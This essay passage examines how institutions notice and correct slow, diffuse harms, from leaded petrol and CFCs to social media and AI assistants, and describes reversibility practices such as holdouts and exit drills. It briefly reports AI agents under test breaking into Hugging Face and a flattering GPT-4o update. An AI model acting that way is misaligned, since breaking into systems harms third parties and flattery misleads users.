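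For forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors, not the government, carried out and paid for all the research on leaded gasoline. Their main expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups and concluded that lead in the body was natural. After critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them and their utensils too. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution. Researchers who study AI could make the same mistake if they treat today's heavy users of feeds and chatbots as the baseline for normal life.

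According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, carmakers in the United States needed catalytic converters to comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. This, more than concern for children's health, led the country to act against leaded petrol. The British government accepted in 1983 that lead should be removed from petrol, but drivers could buy leaded petrol until 2000.

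The history of leaded petrol gives some support to both sides. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, yet the country later gave it up and children's blood lead levels fell quickly, so widespread use did not make lead impossible to remove. But lead does mostly permanent damage to a developing brain, so the correction came too late for several generations of children.

### Why governments acted faster on ozone

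CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that ultraviolet light would break them up there and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. They could detect the drop because they had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s. Two years later, researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose, a pattern that rival explanations, such as a change in the winds, did not predict.

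Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had finished analysing data from that year's research flights into the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty committed governments to halving their use of the main CFCs and required regular reviews of the science. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the limits, and industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

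CFCs had few producers and good substitutes, which helped, but leaded petrol had the same advantages. The Ethyl Corporation controlled the American supply of the additive, and alcohol also prevented knocking. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel. By 1925, after his company had invested in lead, he and his boss were telling the public that no alternative existed.

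One difference may be who stood to profit from the substitute. Large chemical companies expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, whereas any farmer or distiller could make alcohol, the substitute for lead. Another is that public scientists measured the ozone layer, while the lead industry paid for the research on lead. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Feeds also have few producers, and a company could easily rank posts in other ways. But feeds look more like leaded petrol than CFCs in that the company may earn less from the alternatives and holds most of the data.

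### The harms missing from the list

The European Environment Agency chose cases to learn whether people could have acted sooner, which favours cases where they acted late. Historians are also less likely to write about hazards that officials dealt with promptly. In this respect, the record makes institutions look slower than they are.

Harms that nobody noticed are missing from the record too, which makes institutions look better. Suppose there have been 100 slow harms, of which people noticed 30 and institutions corrected 25. A historian who studied the known harms would find that institutions corrected 83% of them, although they corrected only 25% of all the harms. There may be hardly any unnoticed harms, but nobody can tell from a list of the noticed ones.

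In a chapter of the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were cases where regulators had acted against a risk that turned out not to be real. That suggests regulators seldom overreact, but many of the other 84 cases were still unresolved or had never led to regulation. The report's publisher also favours precaution, and a sceptic might have classified some cases differently.

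### Social media in Europe and Australia

The same measures can be applied to newer technologies, although some of the entries are still blank.

| | Engagement-ranked feeds | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | About 2009 | 2022 |
| First credible warning of slow harm | 2018 or earlier | 2024 or earlier |
| Accepted attribution | None for lasting harm | None for lasting harm |
| First binding action | 2023: European Union | 2025: New York and California |
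| Damage that remained | Unknown | Unknown |

Facebook's staff were reporting problems with the feed by 2018, and the first binding rules followed within about five years, before researchers had agreed on how large the harm was or whether it existed. This counts against the claim that institutions always wait for proof.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that these are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including harm to minors and to public well-being. Regulators can therefore act against a risky design without first finding someone it has injured.

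EU regulators have been slow to use their power to act against addictive design. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings two years later. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks TikTok's infinite scroll can put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission could fine the company up to 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if its owner, ByteDance, made the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok rejected the findings entirely. In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

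Australia went further by requiring major platforms, since December 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the rule took effect and again three months afterwards. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents said they had used a fake account, and many borrowed someone else's.

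Daily social media use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen in every age group, the rule may have had a modest effect. It may do more for children who have not yet started using social media, but three months is too short to tell. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access.

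Because the rule reduces use only slightly, it is also a poor test of whether social media does harm. Suppose that quitting improves a teenager's well-being by 0.05 SD but only 15% of teenagers quit. The average improvement across all teenagers is then 0.0075 SD, and researchers would need about 284,000 people per group to detect it, instead of the 6,400 they would need if everyone quit. A government that saw no improvement could easily conclude that social media was harmless when the rule had failed to keep most teenagers off it.

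### American trials that mostly ended early

Thousands of Americans have sued social media companies, and judges have combined the cases into two groups of more than 3,000 each. The judges planned to try a few representative cases, called bellwethers, so both sides could learn how juries would decide and what the remaining cases were worth.

The first of these trials ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury ordered the companies to pay $6 million. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta is appealing.

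The next trials in the series produced no verdicts. In July YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with a Florida teenager, who then dropped his case against Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). By early November all four companies had settled with two more teenagers. The law professor Eric Goldman points out that settlements deprive everyone of the information that bellwether trials were supposed to provide (quoted in Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but do not want to risk an enormous verdict from an unsympathetic jury.

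The states' case against Meta also ended early, with a settlement less than ten days after the trial began. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved it the same day. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes terms beyond the payment. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and have no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm.

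The limit falls to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms. This condition addresses the risk that Meta could lose users to competitors by acting alone. Clarke gives this risk as one reason to expect people to keep a bad measure. The settlement also gives an independent auditor broad access to information and the right to take concerns to the states. The auditor mainly checks compliance, so its work may not reveal how much harm the platforms have done.

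Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. American tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998, long after scientists had agreed that smoking caused cancer.

A separate trial in New Mexico suggests that juries find deception about privacy easier to judge than deception about content removal. In September 2026, jurors found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy, but that the state had not proved its claim that Facebook lied about removing harmful content. The privacy claim concerned a personality quiz that collected data from about 87 million profiles for the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that the jurors counted over 43 million violations. The judge will set the penalty, which would exceed $215 billion at the maximum of $5,000 per violation.

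### Laws on chatbots and frontier models

The first American laws on companion chatbots came within about three years of ChatGPT's release. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they are talking to a machine. For users known to be minors, California also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. The laws followed reports of teenagers dying after long conversations with chatbots, and they deal mainly with that danger. Apart from the reminders, they do little for a user who slowly loses touch with friends.

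Schools have acted on a slower harm. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI (Education Week, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

The districts had little evidence to guide them. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban on all use may therefore prevent some learning along with some harm.

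The leading proposals in Congress mainly address acute dangers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, 2026) describes three that were pending in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties.

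Evaluators can test before release whether a model helps people build weapons or breaks into computers, but they cannot observe what five years of use will do to people's friendships. Government evaluators inside companies might be able to ask for long-term studies, but someone would have to give them that job. Liability for a model's actions also suits a break-in better than harm spread across a million slightly flattering answers.

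According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the Act's ban on manipulative systems can cover harm that accumulates over time, but only if the harm is significant. Hacker and colleagues criticise another part of the Act, which links systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A smaller model that millions of people use every day could do widespread harm without reaching that threshold.

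### What each institution needs before it can act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI four months later, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. About two years passed between the first newspaper reports on Instagram's internal research and the states' lawsuit against Meta, and the harm the states alleged had been building for longer. Four months is only the time California took to file its case. The break-in had a date, a victim and computer records, which made it easier to bring a case.

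| Institution | What it needs | What a diffuse harm usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | An injured person and proof that the defendant caused the injury | Proof about any particular person |
| Regulators | Legal authority, and evidence that will survive a challenge | An agreed measure of harm |
| Insurers | Past losses from which to estimate future ones | Claims |
| The press | An event, a victim or a revealing document | An event |

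The difficulty for courts is partly mathematical. If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by r and otherwise leaves people's risk alone, the chance that it caused a particular user's illness is

(r − 1) ÷ r

Doll and Hill's figures imply an r of about 14 for smoking and lung cancer, so the chance that smoking caused a given smoker's cancer was about 93%. In the earlier example of a feed that raised the rate of depression from 5% to 5.21%, r is 1.042 and the chance is only 4%. If a court requires proof on the balance of probabilities and relies on such averages, r must be greater than 2 for a claimant to win. Each of the 210,000 extra people with depression would therefore lose, even if everyone agreed that the feed had harmed that many people.

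Courts can also consider evidence about the particular person, as the Los Angeles jury did. States can avoid much of the problem by suing over deception, because they then need to prove what a company knew and what it told the public. This works only if the company knew about the harm, so deception would be harder to prove against a company that never measured how its product affected people.

Regulators can act without identifying individual victims, but they need something to measure. They could limit lead in gasoline by grams per gallon, but they cannot yet set a comparable limit on flattery by AI systems, and they would have to defend any number they chose in court.

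Insurers could in principle discourage harmful designs by charging more to cover them. But they need past claims to calculate a price, and nobody files a claim for a harm that hasn't been traced to a product. Insurers also depend on losses not all arriving at once. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, and the claims are independent, $20 million will cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the firms use the same AI model and a single value error affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the next. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

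Journalists can report a slow harm if somebody leaks a document, as happened at Facebook, or if one case is shocking enough. Reports about severe cases can lead to quick action, but lawmakers then tend to write rules for those cases, as they did with companion chatbots. A harm may also be corrected because it conflicts with another interest, as when carmakers' need to protect catalytic converters helped to remove lead from petrol. A slow harm that produces no leaks or tragedies and conflicts with no other interest could last much longer.

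### Acting before anyone has proved the cause

Governments that act early risk a different mistake. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts against Meta and YouTube rest on science that experts reject. If so, companies trying to avoid lawsuits may remove features that help isolated teenagers. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics also think the terms would be unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. A remedy can also cause new harm even when the original worry was right. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

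Whether to act early depends partly on how hard each mistake would be to undo. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product does $1 billion of harm a year, and that researchers will know in five years. A ban would prevent the harm but cost $400 million a year in lost benefits. The expected costs are then:

| Situation | Ban now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Either decision is easy to reverse | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
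| Removing a harmful product later costs an extra $3 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| The same, but a mistaken ban lasts five more years | $3.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

Waiting is better in the first row. In the second, lock-in makes waiting more harmful, so an early ban is better. In the third, the ban itself is hard to remove, so waiting is better again. The concern about locked-in products therefore applies to locked-in laws as well. A ban that expires unless legislators renew it would bring the harms back to those in the second row.

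Less drastic measures are often easier to justify. The Montreal Protocol began with a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments tightened it as they learned more. A partial measure can also produce evidence. New York City bans AI only for students below high school, so researchers could study how students' learning changes once they are allowed to use it, though they would have to separate the effect of AI from the other effects of changing schools. A nationwide ban on everyone would make this comparison impossible.

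### A fairer count of successes and failures

Historians could estimate how often institutions act in time by starting from warnings instead of disasters. They would randomly sample credible warnings from medical journals and government hearings between 1950 and 1990, without first looking up what happened next. For each, they would record whether later research confirmed the harm, how widely people were using the product at the time of the first binding rule, and how much damage remained.

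An estimate of how long institutions take to correct diffuse harms would have to include the harms they haven't corrected. Suppose ten warnings proved right, and institutions corrected four of the harms after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, while the other six still continued after 50. The median delay is 25 years for the four corrected harms, but more than 50 years for all ten.

This would still miss harms that nobody warned about. To estimate how many there are, two teams could search the same health and social records separately. If one team found 20 harms and the other found 15, with 10 in common, the first team would have found two thirds of the second team's harms. If it also found two thirds of all harms, the total would be about 30, including five that both teams missed. The true number would probably be higher, because harms that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other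 too.

A better test is becoming possible for social media, because Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards restrictions like Australia's. If these countries introduce them at different times, researchers can compare children of the same age across countries and measure sleep, loneliness and time with friends as well as social media use. They should choose these measures in advance and first check that the rules reduce use.

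Optimists would have good evidence if most confirmed warnings led to effective rules while many people were still not using the product, and if the delays had shortened over time. If rules usually came after nearly everyone had adopted the product but still removed most of the harm, the delays would be harmful but would not amount to lock-in. Pessimists would have the better case if most confirmed harms continued for decades after researchers had established the cause, particularly where the people affected could not easily stop using the product.

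## Deployment practices that keep reversal possible

People can prepare for slow harms that may be noticed late by keeping it practical to change course. Some practices shorten the delays between the start of a harm and its remedy, and others postpone lock-in. Most have to begin before anyone knows of a problem, so an organisation must spend resources on them without knowing whether it will need them.

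| Practice | How it helps | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term holdout groups | People see a harm and trace it sooner | Good for effects on use, thin for well-being |
| Staggered rollout | The same, including harms that spread through a community | Good, but companies rarely plan it for this purpose |
| Practice floors | Staff can still work without the system | Recent practice goes with better skill; the rules themselves are little tested |
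| Exit plans and drills | Removal takes less time and money | Drills expose broken plans, but few have involved AI |
| Triggers agreed in advance | A finding leads to action sooner | Good in medical trials, almost none for slow harms from AI |

### Long-term holdout groups

Suppose a company keeps a random 1% of its 100 million users off a new system as a holdout group. Chance hardly affects the average of the other 99 million, so the standard error depends almost entirely on the million people held out. The smallest effect that the company can reliably detect is

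2.8 ÷ √1,000,000 ≈ 0.003 SD

A harm that grew by 0.02 SD a year would reach that size in about seven weeks. But that figure applies only to things the company records for everyone, such as clicks. To learn about loneliness, the company has to ask people, and its ability to detect a harm then depends on how many answer.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes long experiments Google used to study how people learn to ignore advertisements. For about three months, one group of users saw the usual advertisements and another saw a changed version. Then both groups saw the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from the earlier months.

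The engineers also tracked the change as it happened. Each day they showed the changed version to a new random sample of people who normally saw the usual one. That day, the sample and the long-exposed group saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before. A chatbot company could measure preference shifts the same way, by asking long-term users and people from a holdout group to judge the same replies.

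*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traced changes in how often people click on ads to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which was good for users and for business. This is strong evidence that a company can detect and correct a slow effect, at least when the effect is costing the company money.

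Facebook has kept a holdout group for much longer. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned some new users, about 0.5% of the total, to see almost no advertisements. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people with and without advertisements in 2022. They offered each person a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount people wanted for giving it up was $31.04 with advertisements and $31.95 without, not a significant difference. But people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so time spent would have been a poor guide to how much they valued it.

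With that many answers, a survey could have detected a difference of about 0.03 SD in well-being. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta, instead asked people how much money they would want to leave the platform, but people may demand money to leave a product that they wish did not exist. Meta had set up the holdout group to check that its systems were working. The experiment was still running in 2024, so keeping a holdout group going is evidently not the main obstacle to this kind of research on a large platform.

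Such long experiments are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have tested some single features for three months or more. Because of the expense, the search team at WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, ran only two long experiments on single features during the period covered by *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023).

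Short experiments may be good enough for most decisions. The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision in 95% of cases. But two months is short, and these experiments measured business results. Teams also tend to stop experiments that are going very badly or very well, so the longest-running ones are not a representative sample.

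The experts named changes to content quality as an exception, and many changes to feeds are of this kind. For a random group of users, Facebook once switched off some of the ranking rules that demote clickbait and similar posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that had looked only at the first month might have dropped the rules for everyone.

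The slower an effect appears, the longer a holdout has to last. Sigerson and colleagues report that when social media ranking changes, the effect on daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its final size. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week experiment will show a little over a quarter of the final effect. If it takes two years for half of the remaining effect to appear, a two-week experiment will show about 1% of the final effect, and a three-month experiment about 8%.

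Holdouts also fail for organisational reasons. According to *SQR* (2018), a LinkedIn paper on online experiments, companies usually leave holdouts running for a long time and then end them "without any learning". The paper recommends starting one only with a clear question in mind. The system may also change so often during the experiment that nobody can tell which version caused the result.

Comparing a holdout group with everyone else can reveal only differences between them. If the group uses last year's chatbot, and it flatters people as much as the current one, the comparison won't detect the flattery. Some members will use a rival's chatbot instead. And if a feed makes politicians more hostile, this affects people in the holdout group too, so the comparison will miss that harm.

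### Staggered rollout

A staggered rollout can reveal some of the harms that spread from users to the people around them. Whole regions or institutions receive the system at different times, ideally in random order, and researchers compare everyone in the early places with everyone in the late ones.

Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, which unintentionally made it possible to compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in student surveys at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The estimate covers whole colleges, so it includes effects on students without accounts. Facebook had no engagement-ranked feed at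 the time, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of ranking. Selective colleges also tended to get Facebook first, so the rollout order wasn't random.

The colleges provided a useful comparison for only a few years, and the study appeared about sixteen years after that period ended. A staggered rollout helps people correct errors only if someone is ready to analyse it straight away.

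Governments have deliberately staggered programmes. In 1998 Mexico began paying poor families to send their children to school and to clinics. The programme started in 320 randomly chosen villages, while 186 others waited about a year and a half. The government could not afford to start everywhere at once, which made the delay easier to justify. An AI company that can serve a whole country on the first day cannot justify a staggered release this way.

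The length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose that a harm grows by 0.02 SD a year and half the regions receive the system two years early. The two groups of regions will then differ by 0.04 SD. If the correlation between residents of the same region is 0.01, regions also differ by chance, and surveying more people in each one cannot remove that. Even with unlimited surveys, researchers would need

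2 × 0.01 × (2.8 ÷ 0.04)² = 98

regions in each group. With a delay of four years they would need about 25. Comparing each region with its own past could reduce these numbers.

People can easily get around a regional delay for a chatbot, because they can reach it from anywhere online. A staggered rollout is better suited to schools, hospitals and government offices, since they decide which tools their staff use. The delay can still fail if institutions scheduled for later hear good reports and demand the system early.

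### Practice floors

A practice floor is a minimum amount of recent practice that people must have in order to keep doing a job. It addresses the problem that Gan and Gan model, in which a good automated checker makes it sensible for an organisation to let human skill decline.

In the United States, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires an operator at a nuclear power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

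The minimum was still in force in July 2026, though the NRC (2026), the country's nuclear regulator, had planned to propose changes to its rules on operators' licences that spring.

Similarly, *Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, and some flight simulators count. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand between take-off and landing, when the autopilot usually flies the plane.

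The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to fill that gap with advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand and warned that constant use of the autopilot does not maintain their skills. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at times, such as when the workload was low, but did not require them to.

Three years later, nobody could say whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Auditors from the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Only two analysed their data to see how much pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, though its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in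 such environments. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm this.

Pilots' own impressions were not a reliable guide to their manual flying skills. The auditors cited a study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where 4 met the FAA's standard. Formal tests can also miss weak manual skills. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could.

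In 2013, the FAA had also required more manual flying in simulator training, but it gave airlines until 2019 to comply. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the agency issued new advice in 2017. In Europe, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, some airlines required full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

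This history suggests that advice without measurement achieves little. But a reactor operator can meet the minimum hours during quiet shifts in which nothing tests her judgement. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of checking without AI, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The organisation would set the minimum according to how many errors its staff must be able to catch. It would not have to estimate how often the AI is likely to fail, which may be unclear from its short history with the system.

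Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases a day with AI and 12 without. Working without it one day a week would reduce her weekly total by 8%, from 100 cases to 92. That is a large reduction to accept for a skill that may never be needed, and it makes sense only where undetected errors are serious. As with the pilots, managers may also stop enforcing the rule when they are busy.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations using AI agents have staff regularly do tasks unaided. They also recommend rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work and planting errors to see whether people catch them. The organisation could give anyone who misses a planted error a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is a kind of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees.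 People might then learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

The evidence for practice floors, which require reviewers to do a minimum amount of unaided work, is indirect. Recent flying predicts how well pilots land by hand, but pilots who fly more may differ in other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign reviewers to different amounts of unaided work and measure their skill a year later.

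### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on competent people being available to oversee AI, but it does little to keep them competent. Its oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, but not most feeds or general-purpose chatbots.

Article 14 requires developers to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

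Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how staff should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check what they can do without it. The two articles also do not require an organisation to show that it could keep operating after a suspension. A regulator might read "necessary competence" as a continuing duty, but the Act sets no test for it. A hospital could therefore comply for years by relying on doctors who trained before AI arrived.

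The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

### Exit plans and drills

An exit plan describes how an organisation would stop using a system, what would replace it, how long the change would take and who would do the work. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have such plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming service to their clients. They have to identify alternatives, plan how to move their data, and test and review the plans.

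These plans mainly cover cases where a supplier fails or its service gets worse. Because rival AI models may share a value error, a plan for slow harms should also include at least one alternative that does not use a similar model. For a bank, this might mean simpler software and extra staff.

Plans go out of date as staff leave and software changes. Suppose that a fallback has a 2% chance of breaking each month without anyone noticing, and that every drill finds and repairs the fault:

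| How often the organisation tests the fallback | Chance that it is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| Every three months | 3% on average |
| Every year | 11% on average |
| Never | 70% after five years |

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. GitLab was supposed to have several ways to restore its data, but it discovered that its regular backups had been failing and that the warning emails had not reached anyone. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

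In about 2010, Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey to randomly switch off some of the company's own servers during working hours. Engineers had to build services that could survive this, and they were at their desks when something went wrong. An organisation that relies on AI could similarly switch off its assistant for a few randomly chosen teams each month. It should give them little warning, because Gan and Gan caution that a drill with extra staff and weeks of preparation would show only what the organisation can do under ideal conditions.

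Such drills take up working time and can harm customers. They are good at showing whether people could cope without a system for a day or a week, but less good at showing whether they could cope permanently, since staff can postpone difficult work until the drill ends.

Data portability makes it easier for customers to leave a provider by letting them take their records with them. EU law gives people the right to a usable copy of much of the personal data they have provided to a company. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to help business customers switch, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. But a rival may not be able to make good use of the records, and portability doesn't help a firm whose staff have forgotten how to do the work themselves.

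Developers can also reverse a change more easily if they keep older models. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because it had an earlier version to restore. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a model is cheap compared with keeping it available to customers, which requires computers and engineers. An older model may lack newer protections against misuse, and restoring it will not help if it has the same fault.

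Organisations can also make a system's approval expire, so that keeping the system requires a decision. The EU does this with pesticides. In most cases it first approves an active ingredient for at most ten years, and manufacturers who want to keep selling it must apply again with up-to-date evidence. But if the review is late through no fault of the manufacturer, the European Commission extends the approval, and some substances have stayed on the market for years as a result. An expiry date for an AI system would need a well-funded reviewer and a working fallback. Otherwise officials would have to choose between renewing the system and causing serious disruption.

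### Triggers agreed in advance

A company that finds a harm may take years to decide whether it is serious enough to act on, as Facebook did with reshared posts. It can shorten this delay by deciding beforehand which results would lead to which actions, while nobody yet knows whom the decision would hurt.

Medical researchers have long set limits in advance for stopping a trial early. In the 1990s the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, randomly assigned 16,608 women to take combined hormone therapy or a placebo. Doctors already prescribed the therapy to millions of women, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. The researchers planned to follow the participants for about eight and a half years, but they ended the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the increase in breast cancer had crossed the limit set for it and the overall risks appeared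 to exceed the benefits.

The therapy was causing about eight extra cases of breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women, too few for any doctor to notice among their own patients. Although the treatment had long been popular, prescriptions fell sharply within a year. But later analyses found a better balance of risks and benefits for women who started treatment soon after menopause, and some doctors think too many of these women gave it up. A trigger can lead people to act on an average that doesn't apply to everyone.

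A company that keeps a holdout group on an older ranking could agree in advance how to respond if that group became less lonely than other users. At a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, it would give the data to outside researchers. At 0.05, it would return half its users to the older ranking and see whether they recovered. Starting with the smaller step would make a false alarm less disruptive.

False alarms become more likely the more often a company checks for harm. Suppose a system does no harm, and the company checks it every three months for five years, each time using all the data collected so far. If the company treats any difference of more than 1.96 standard errors as real, it has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in the 20 checks. Raising the threshold to about 2.7 standard errors lowers that chance to 5%, but then a real harm has to grow larger before anyone acts.

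The company could abandon the trigger when it is reached. Its promise to act is more credible if an independent board sees the data first, as in medical trials, or if a contract or law requires the action. Leading AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build weapons, but public thresholds for slow effects on users are rare. Triggers also work only for harms that somebody thought to measure.

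The remedy needs a comparison group as well, in case it backfires like the Chinese video platform's sleep reminders.

### What reversibility costs and who would pay for it

All these practices give up some benefit if the system turns out to be good. Suppose an AI product is worth $100 a year to each of 10 million people. Withholding it from 1% of them for ten years would lose $100 million of the $10 billion in total benefits. Making half of them wait two years would lose $1 billion. In this example, a holdout group is the better choice unless the main worry is effects on whole communities.

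The lost benefit is harder to accept when the people losing it are sick. Doctors might reasonably refuse to withhold an AI system that finds more cancers, and a trial can include a rule for stopping early if the benefit is clear. But a system that does good at first can do harm later, like the feed in the earlier friendship example. One compromise is to give nearly everyone the system and keep a small holdout group of volunteers who can leave whenever they like.

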